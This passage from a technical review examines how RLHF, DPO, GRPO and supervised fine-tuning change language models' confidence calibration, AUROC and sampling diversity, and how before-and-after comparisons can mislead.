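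A small $\beta$ therefore turns a mild preference into near-certainty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that repeating the process has the same effect, because $k$ rounds, each starting from the result of the last, have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/k$. Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its final size. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning in an experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

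DPO has the same optimum if its training pairs reflect the true preference rates. But if each pair appears with only one verdict, nothing in the data indicates that 30% of people disagree. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, however wide it already is. The push to widen the gap weakens in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the gap multiplied by $\beta$. This factor drops from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to 0.018 at $m = 4$. Long training can still harm calibration and accuracy. Between the first and tenth passes of DPO on a Mistral 7B model, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

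### When the order survives

When a question has two possible answers, the confidence in one of them increases with its log-odds. Whether RLHF preserves the ranking of questions by confidence therefore depends on how the reward gap between the answers varies across questions. The table shows two questions on which the starting model has confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Reward gap in favour of the model's answer | Confidence, question 1 | Confidence, question 2 |
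|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 on both questions | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Half the starting log-odds | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 on question 1, 1 on question 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

An equal gap on every question adds the same amount to all the log-odds, and a gap proportional to the starting log-odds multiplies them all by the same factor, as a lower temperature does. Both change the scores without reordering them. In the last row, the order reverses, which lowers AUROC if the model answers only question 1 correctly and raises it if the model answers only question 2 correctly. Rewards that tend to be higher for correct answers can therefore improve the ranking, while rewards for qualities unrelated to correctness add noise to it.

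A reward for style can change which answer a model is most likely to give if that style is more common with some answers than with others. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 60% of its replies and Sydney in 40%, and training rewards assertive replies regardless of the city named. If half of the replies naming each city sound assertive, the reward multiplies the total probability of both cities by the same factor, so the split remains 60/40. Now suppose that 90% of the Sydney replies sound assertive, but still only half of the Canberra replies. With an extra reward of 1 for assertive replies and $\beta = 0.5$, the factors are 6.75 for Sydney and 4.19 for Canberra. Sydney's probability rises to 52%, so the model's most likely answer is now wrong.

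Sharpening alone can also change how questions with three or more options rank by confidence, just as raising the temperature did in an earlier example. Take one question with option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which is the same as halving the temperature, gives top values of 0.51 and 0.63. The first question now has the lower confidence, because its second option is almost as likely as its top one. This cannot happen with two options, because the top probability $p$ fixes the other one, and $p^2/(p^2 + (1-p)^2)$ increases with $p$.

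Describing RLHF's effect as an increasing function of the original scores, as in the earlier example of inflated scores, is therefore only an approximation, and it may be more accurate on some questions than on others. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, layer by layer. When both versions chose the same option, their internal predictions differed little and mainly their confidence changed, but when they chose different options, the predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

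### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Rewards can also shape the confidence a model states in words or numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They used RewardBench, which has about 3,000 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They gave each answer a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

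The models tested were ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model whose probabilities imply a reward. The table shows how often each model gave the higher reward to the first answer in a comparison.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer vs. worse answer, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer with high vs. low confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer with high vs. low confidence | 87% | 59% |
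| Worse answer with high confidence vs. better answer with low | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM's bias towards stated confidence reversed many of its quality rankings. Without stated confidence, it ranked the worse answer higher in only 8% of cases. Tulu 2 DPO had a weaker bias. It ranked the worse answer higher in 25% of cases without stated confidence and 36% with it.

Leng and colleagues also tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, before and after preference training. A Llama 3 8B model and Tulu 2 7B both gave a wide range of confidence scores before the training and mostly high scores after it. The bias in reward models could explain the change, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Preference data rarely include explicit confidence scores, so any effect of the bias would probably come from a more general reward for sounding sure.

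A reward for confidence can make a model's stated scores nearly useless for ranking its answers, even if the reward is equal for right and wrong answers. For example, suppose a model states a confidence of either 9 or 3. Before tuning, it states 9 on 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. Training then adds 3 to the log-odds of stating 9 for every answer. The model now states 9 on 98% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.52 because nearly all pairs of right and wrong answers are tied. The probability of the token "9" still tends to be higher for right answers, so someone with access to token probabilities could use them to rank the answers.

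### Three ways to continue training the same model

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured both AUROC and ECE after further training the tuned version of Qwen3 4B separately with three methods. Each method ran for 1,600 steps on questions from the same collection. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers as targets. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled eight answers per question, gave each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and raised the probability of answers whose reward was above the group's average. DPO paired the correct answers with rejected ones.

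The seven tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, AG News (sorting news articles by topic), HellaSwag, GSM8K, and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents. On the first four, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the label probabilities summed to one. On the other three, where the model wrote its own answer, the researchers asked it "Is this answer correct?" and used the rescaled probability of "Yes".

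| AUROC | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.817 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| AG News | 0.750 | 0.842 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| HellaSwag | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.850 |
| GSM8K | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.886 | 0.850 |
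| Average AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| Average ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| Average accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both AUROC and ECE on every test. On average, GRPO left AUROC practically unchanged and improved ECE, contrary to the abstract's statement that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". DPO also improved ECE but lowered average AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. When nearly every answer has a confidence close to 1, each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by about a point. The accuracy gains account for most of GRPO's ECE improvement and about two-thirds of DPO's.

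Average AUROC was stable after GRPO, but the change differed between the two kinds of test. AUROC rose on all three tests where the model judged its own answers, by an average of 0.030, and fell by an average of 0.017 over the four tests that used label probabilities. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and GRPO rewarded the model for judging them correctly, so part of the reward directly favoured a useful confidence score on the self-judged tests.

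DPO's lower average comes almost entirely from GSM8K. Without that test, average AUROC is 0.812 at the start and 0.811 after DPO. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer, rather than to a wrong one. This may have contributed to the drop, although AUROC rose on TriviaQA without documents, which used the same kind of pair.

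The researchers also split the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. On TriviaQA, the starting model's top six groups all had an average confidence that rounded to 1.000, yet accuracy rose from 45% to 94% across them. The scores were useless as probabilities but still ranked the answers well. After DPO, accuracy on GSM8K was 82% in the least confident group and between 93% and 98% in the other nine, where it did not rise steadily with confidence. Ties may be part of the reason, because the researchers read only the 20 most likely tokens, and confidence was exactly 1 whenever "No" was not among them.

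The experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF than its design suggests because, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, Qwen3 4B had already gone through reinforcement learning. It therefore shows how more training affects an already sharpened model rather than how the first round affected a base model. If the first round caused most of the damage, a second would cause little more.

The result for supervised fine-tuning is also unusually favourable, because the training included examples that taught the model to mark its own answers right or wrong on the kinds of question used in the tests. Ordinary chat data contain few such examples. The gain from 0.806 to 0.879 shows that supervised training on correctness can improve a confidence score, but it does not show that all supervised fine-tuning will. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports both gains and losses in the prediction rejection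 ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. In one set of results, supervised fine-tuning raised the ratio for average token probability from 0 to 0.33 on English-to-Afrikaans translation but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.02 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

### Changes from stage to stage

Tulu 3 is an open family of models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers released the version from each training stage, so researchers can follow a model from pretraining onwards. Huang and colleagues tested these versions on the same trivia questions as their other models, again counting an answer as confident if its probability is at least 0.95. The fourth column is this report's calculation from the two before it.

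| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% | 1.94 |

Every training stage made the model more confident. At a fixed threshold of 0.95, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 4% to 13%. This doesn't mean that the ranking of answers by confidence got worse, because the share of answers accepted also rises, from 7% for the base model to 28% for the final model. Lowering the base model's threshold to accept 28% of its answers would also let in more errors. The counts are inexact too, since the base model makes 63 confident errors in this test and 38 in the paper's main comparison.

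The same measurements on the Mistral-based Zephyr models show how a change in reply length can hide a change in confidence. The base model made 186 confident errors, the version after supervised fine-tuning made 13, and the version after DPO made 655. Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened the typical reply from three tokens to about ten, which makes an average probability of 0.95 harder to reach because more of the words could have been different. The drop to 13 therefore may not mean the model became more cautious. First-token entropy fell at both stages, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence over meanings instead, found that the DPO version of a closely related series was badly calibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better.

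In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence ranks maths problems and solutions after different kinds of training. They trained copies of the tuned Qwen2.5 7B using supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, GRPO, and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token. Their confidence score is higher when the next-token distribution is more concentrated.

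The researchers first computed the score before the model began writing and tested whether it ranked problems the model would solve above those it would not. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning, average of four tests | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, top 10% vote |
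|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.594 | 0.613 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 0.580 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 0.255 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems the model got wrong. On MATH500, by far the largest of the four tests, reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.745, better than the starting model's. The score therefore still carried information about correctness after reinforcement learning, but in the opposite direction. Confidence before reasoning depends only on the first token of the solution, so it may reflect how the model starts its replies more than how hard the problem is.

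Once the solutions were complete, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful of the four, and filtering by it raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Filtering lowered accuracy for the supervised and distilled models, but discarding 90% of the votes can do that by itself, so these losses don't prove that confidence ranked their solutions badly. However, Li and colleagues also found that the distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones later in the reasoning. The same training can therefore improve or ruin a ranking, depending on where in the answer researchers measure confidence.

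Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse during a single training run. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate stated confidence lowered ECE over time but also lowered AUROC.

Some evidence suggests that tuning improves both measures. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The tuned versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size, whether confidence was measured by the probability of the response, a number the model stated, or another model's rating of the hedging in the response.

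This seems to contradict the MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which tuning made Qwen3 models worse calibrated, but the two studies used different methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probability of a single option letter, whereas Tao and colleagues had each model reason briefly, answer in a fixed format and state its uncertainty. Base models have not been trained to follow such instructions, so the format may explain part of their poor results. Tao and colleagues' token score also averages over the whole response, including the reasoning, so it can behave quite differently from the probability of the final answer.

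## When repeated sampling stops revealing errors

Scores computed from repeated sampling depend on whether a model's answers differ, so they can become less informative when training concentrates probability on one answer. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.97 on one question and 0.999 on another. The two questions can still be ranked by probability, but ten samples will usually all agree on each question.

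### How unanimous samples become ties

If a model gives its preferred answer with probability $p$, ten samples will all give that answer with probability $p^{10}$, which is 3% at $p = 0.70$, 35% at 0.90 and 90% at 0.99. A base model at 0.70 will therefore almost always show some disagreement, while a tuned version at 0.99 will usually show none.

When all ten sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, semantic entropy is 0, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. If this happens on every question, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is exactly 0.5. Sample agreement fails too, because it equals 1 on all of these questions.

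Usually only some questions produce unanimous samples. Let $s_+$ be the share of correctly answered questions with a single group, $s_-$ the same share for wrongly answered ones, and $A$ the AUROC of semantic entropy on the questions with several groups. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = s_+(1 - s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_+ s_- + (1 - s_+)(1 - s_-)\,A$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the correct answer is unanimous, which semantic entropy ranks correctly. The second covers the ties, and the third covers pairs in which the samples disagree on both questions. Pairs in which only the wrong answer is unanimous add nothing because semantic entropy ranks them incorrectly.

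Take $A = 0.7$. If samples are unanimous on 80% of correctly answered questions and 20% of wrongly answered ones, AUROC is 0.83. If they are unanimous on 80% of both, it is 0.51. Unanimity can therefore be good evidence that an answer is right, and it does most damage when wrong answers are unanimous as often as right ones. With equal shares $s_+ = s_- = s$, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - s)^2 (A - 0.5)$$

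so unanimity on 40% of questions leaves only 36% of the margin over chance.

Tomani and colleagues used an unscaled average, which avoids these ties. This may be one reason semantic entropy held up, on average, in their tests of Llama 2.

### How much tuning narrows the answers

Researchers knew that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied before they studied the effect on uncertainty scores. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Semantic entropy loses all its information only on questions where all the sampled answers agree, and less varied answers can still disagree.

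Liu measured how often a model's repeated answers to a question all fall into one group. In the main test, the tuned Qwen3 14B answered 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 40 tokens. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions under one grouping rule and for 79% under another.

The rule behind the 40% figure compares pairs of adjacent characters. It merges two answers if the pairs they share make up at least 0.4 of all the distinct pairs in the two answers combined. The rule behind the 79% figure compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and merges answers whose embeddings are similar enough.

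Neither rule checks whether the answers agree. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share about half of their character pairs, so the first rule would merge them. The single-group rate also depends on the threshold, and fell from 59% to 29% when the threshold was raised from 0.2 to 0.6.

Liu also grouped the answers by mutual entailment, as Kuhn and colleagues did. On the first 200 questions, three entailment models put all the answers in a single group for 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the character rule. Liu considers entailment too strict. For instance, when asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, the model always replied that they pass through harmlessly but added different details each time, so the answers need not entail each other. That is a fair objection to the 6% to 9% figures. But the character rule can also merge conflicting answers,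 so Liu is wrong to treat the 40% estimate as conservative.

Changing the sampling did not remove the problem. The character rule gave a single-group rate of 46% with three samples per question and 40% with seven or ten. In a smaller test, with five samples on each of 50 questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the rate from 62% to 38%. Allowing longer answers had a larger proportional effect. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts have more room to differ in wording.

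Liu then compared several models on the first 200 questions, using the character rule for all of them. Zephyr and Tulu 3 are the two open model series whose training stages were mentioned earlier.

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
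| Zephyr, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Tuning made Qwen's sampled answers much less varied, but in the other model families the samples rarely all agreed. The headline rate of 40% therefore applies to one model on one set of short-answer questions.

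The base Qwen model's ten answers to each question formed 9.26 groups on average, out of a possible ten, and its average semantic entropy was 2.16 out of a possible 2.30. A score near its maximum on almost every question may also rank answers poorly. Liu reports no AUROC for the base model, so the comparison shows that tuning removed variety, but it doesn't show that semantic entropy detected errors better before tuning.

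### Which training stage is responsible

Liu blames DPO for the narrowing, mainly because Zephyr's single-group rate rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, or from three to eight of 200 questions. But Zephyr's average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each of the two stages, which suggests that both contributed. In Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average and the later stages reversed most of the drop. Qwen3 showed by far the strongest effect, but no version from between the stages is public, so Liu could not test where its narrowing began.

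A larger study suggests that the loss of diversity depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, along three training routes. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

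| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, supervised fine-tuning did nearly all the narrowing and left little for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is because the Think fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. The two routes are not independent, though, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think version. The −38 in the table therefore reflects a large loss followed by a partial recovery.

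When the Think models had to answer without reasoning first, their accuracy fell on hard tasks but their final answers stayed about as uniform as before, so reasoning was not the cause of the uniformity.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. With wrong answers left out, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. If tuning leads a model to answer correctly where it used to guess, its answers should repeat, and this does no harm to semantic entropy. The harm comes when the model repeats an error. Huang and colleagues found many repeated errors among the confident errors of tuned models, but neither Liu nor Karouzos and colleagues measured how tuning changes their frequency.

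### What unanimity did to AUROC

Liu compared semantic entropy with average token entropy for the tuned Qwen3 14B on TruthfulQA, using the character rule to form groups.

| Questions | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Those with a single group (40%) | 0.603 | 0.500 |
| Those with several groups (60%) | 0.587 | 0.572 |

Semantic entropy's 0.500 follows from how Liu selected these questions. All the samples for each question fell into one group, so every question has a semantic entropy of 0 and every pair of questions is tied. Semantic entropy would score 0.500 for any model on questions selected this way, however well it worked on the rest. The selection did not determine token entropy's score of 0.603, which shows that the model's probabilities still contained a little information about errors on these questions.

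The gap between the two scores is only 0.05 over all 790 questions. It is statistically significant (corrected $p = 0.04$), but neither score would be much use for filtering answers.

The table also lets us estimate how often right and wrong answers were unanimous. The judge, a small Llama model, marked 54.6% of the answers correct. With that share, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.548 if the sampled answers formed a single group for about 42% of the correctly answered questions and 38% of the wrongly answered ones. Unanimity was almost unrelated to correctness, which explains semantic entropy's poor result better than the 40% rate alone.

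Repeated sampling is likely to miss errors on TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. The labels are also noisy. The judge agreed with the dataset's reference answers in only 77% of the cases where the references gave a clear verdict, and random labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5.

Two of Liu's other results are more favorable to sampling. On the same questions, the probability of "True" did worse than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.427. When Liu let the tuned Mistral 7B write up to 200 tokens, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.625 with the character rule and 0.639 with entailment. It may have helped that Mistral's answers varied more than Qwen's, but the length limit was also different.

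*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. This is a reason to expect token entropy and semantic entropy to diverge. Liu makes the stronger claim that tuning preserves uncertainty about tokens while destroying variety among answers. The evidence is that Zephyr's average token entropy after DPO was still 66% of the base model's. But its average number of answer groups was 86% of the base model's, so token entropy fell more than the variety of answers did.

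Liu recommends treating sampling scores as unreliable if more than 5% of questions produce a single group. This threshold is hard to justify. If 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong answers come from single-group questions, semantic entropy still keeps 90% of its margin over chance. If half the questions produce a single group, and the model answers all of those correctly and all the others wrongly, AUROC is 1. Comparing the single-group rates of right and wrong answers on a set of graded questions would be a more useful check.

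### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Matta and colleagues compared sample agreement before and after RLHF, using Llama 3.1 70B and Nemotron, a version of that model that NVIDIA trained further with RLHF. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with unambiguous answers. They drew 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B | Nemotron |
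|---|---|---|
| AUROC of sample agreement | 0.591 | 0.498 |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.365 | 0.325 |

Calibration improved slightly, though it remained poor, while the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones fell to chance. The usual claim is the reverse, that RLHF harms calibration but preserves the ranking. Both changes can happen together if average agreement moves closer to accuracy while differences in agreement between answers no longer correlate with correctness.

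Matta and colleagues used 200 questions for this comparison, which is too few to establish the drop in AUROC, and they give no confidence interval. With 200 questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08 if the model answers half of them correctly, and about ±0.10 if it answers only 40 correctly. Liu's 200-question results have intervals of about ±0.09. Sampling sixteen answers per question doesn't add much precision, because answers to the same question are not independent. If the errors in the two AUROCs are independent, the difference of 0.093 is about 1.3 to 1.6 standard errors, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

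The comparison's starting model is also unclear. The appendix lists an AUROC of 0.591 and a calibration error of 0.365 for the tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper's list of models includes neither Llama 3.1 70B nor Nemotron. The starting model therefore seems to have been tuned already. If so, the experiment measures either the effect of further RLHF or a difference between two tuned models.

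Matta and colleagues' data are compatible with a large loss of discrimination after RLHF, a small one or none. The data therefore don't support their conclusion that alignment comes at the "direct expense" of accurate uncertainty estimates. Nor do they support the claim in the abstract that RLHF improves "usefulness metrics", which the paper defines to include AUROC.

### Tuned models on which sampling works

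Sampling worked much better in Matta and colleagues' main experiment, which tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, far above verbalized confidence and the probability of "True", so this model's samples were still useful for detecting wrong answers after tuning. Agreement was also the best calibrated of the three, with a calibration error of 0.251 against 0.778 and 0.700.

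The researchers also measured sample agreement in other tuned models, using 200 questions for each. AUROC was 0.558 for Llama 3 8B, 0.617 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 0.737 for both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B. Liu measured 0.548 for semantic entropy on Qwen3 14B.

The choice of questions may explain much of that difference. A model may answer differently each time when asked about an obscure fact it hasn't learned, but it will tend to repeat a misconception it has learned. Matta and colleagues also grouped the answers with a language model instead of comparing character pairs.

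The two studies also scored different things. Semantic entropy gives one value per question, but Matta and colleagues graded every sampled answer and gave each its own agreement score. If eight of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and two name Sydney, each Canberra answer scores 0.8 and each Sydney answer scores 0.2, so the wrong answers score lower. Semantic entropy is the same for all ten. The measured performance of agreement therefore includes detecting occasional errors on questions that the model usually answers correctly, a task that does not arise when researchers grade only one answer per question.

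*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested sampling on much longer answers. The study collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 tuned models, including several reasoning models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

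The models generated ten solutions to each arithmetic problem, and a solution's confidence was the share of the other nine that reached the same result. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately ten times, and a judgment's confidence was the share of the other nine that agreed with it.

The researchers compared this score with verbalized confidence, the probability of "True" and claim-conditioned probability, which combines token-level scores after checking whether likely alternative tokens would change the meaning. Only answer agreement was well calibrated across models and datasets. Verbalized confidence and the probability of "True" clustered near the top of the scale. Claim-conditioned probability multiplied so many factors that it was close to zero for almost every long answer.

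These results are encouraging for sampling, but they mostly concern calibration. Müller and colleagues summarize each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting every non-empty bin equally. If a model's sampled answers all agree on 95% of questions, the other 5% can produce a high correlation even if most errors are among the unanimous answers. Müller and colleagues plot AUROC in an appendix but don't use it to judge the methods. They also leave base models out of this experiment because those models handled the task poorly, so the experiment cannot show whether tuning made answer agreement better or worse.

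Müller and colleagues acknowledge that answer agreement fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, but they infer from the good calibration that this was not a systematic problem on their tasks. Their questions test scientific knowledge and calculation, where a model can go wrong in many different ways, so repeated errors may well be rarer than on TruthfulQA.

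## What can distort a before-and-after comparison

A score's AUROC depends on which errors it has to detect, and a tuned model corrects some of its base model's mistakes and makes new ones. The AUROCs before and after tuning therefore measure how well the score detects different sets of errors, even if both models answer the same questions.

### When the errors change

Suppose a base model answers five questions. Its two correct answers have confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, and its three wrong ones have 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in only one of them (0.85 against 0.80), so AUROC is 5/6. Tuning then corrects the answers at 0.30 and 0.20, raises the confidence of both to 0.95 and changes nothing else. Three of the four correct answers now have a higher confidence than the one remaining error,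 so AUROC falls to 3/4.

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.61 | 0.91 |

AUROC fell because tuning removed the two errors that were easiest to detect. The remaining error became slightly easier to detect. Three-quarters of the tuned model's correct answers had higher confidence than that error, up from half of the base model's.

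*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers should not directly compare error-detection AUROCs between models, because each model's mistakes create a different detection problem. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) show how misleading the comparison can be. They took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 images and turned its 300 least confident correct answers into errors, without changing any confidence score. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. They recommend using the area under the risk-coverage curve, which got worse after the change.

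*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC. It argues that a real model is unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence after changing its answer, and that the altered classifier's confidence is in fact a better guide to its errors. Across 523 image classifiers, AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy. The paper also objects that the area under the risk-coverage curve improves with accuracy even when the scores cannot rank the answers.

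The low correlation is good evidence that AUROC does not generally penalize accurate image classifiers. But a before-and-after comparison often involves only one pair of models, and a change in their errors can still raise or lower AUROC.

### Prompts, refusals and mixed datasets

The prompt can affect AUROC more than tuning does, as the chat template did for one score in the tests by Srey and colleagues. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets, with and without five solved examples in the prompt to show the desired answer format. The examples raised the average AUROC of length-normalized predictive entropy from 0.617 to 0.759, while the average for semantic entropy rose only from 0.760 to 0.773. If researchers give examples only to the base model, because the tuned one already answers in the right format, they may mistake the effect of the examples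 for damage from tuning.

Without suitable prompts for the base model, the comparison may instead be biased in favor of the tuned model. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that all the scores they tested did poorly on base models, and they recommend evaluating those models separately. Tuning could then appear to improve a score only because it makes the model's answers more orderly.

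Refusals can also distort the comparison. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong answers, while Matta and colleagues left them out. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.75, and tuning teaches it to refuse 20 of the 40 questions it used to get wrong. If those 20 errors had typical scores and the other scores stay the same, leaving out the refusals keeps AUROC at 0.75. Counting them as wrong lowers AUROC to 0.375 if the model refuses in a stock phrase that is more probable than any correct answer, but raises it to 0.875 if the refusals have the lowest confidence of all.

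Pooling easy and hard datasets can make a useless score look good. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on every question in an easy dataset, where it gets 90 of 100 right, and 0.5 on every question in a hard one, where it gets 30 of 100 right. AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset because every question has the same score. In the pooled data it is 0.81, because most correct answers come from the easy set and most wrong ones from the hard set.

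If tuning raises accuracy on the hard set to 70% and leaves the confidence scores unchanged, the pooled AUROC falls to 0.66, even though the score is just as useless within each dataset as before. The pooled figure is still relevant if users ask the same mixture of questions, but it cannot show whether tuning made errors harder to detect among similar questions. Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset, as Tomani et al. and Plaut et al. did, avoids this problem.

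### Grading errors

Even random grading errors can create an apparent effect of tuning. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive how such errors change AUROC. Let $p$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

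$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p + q - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

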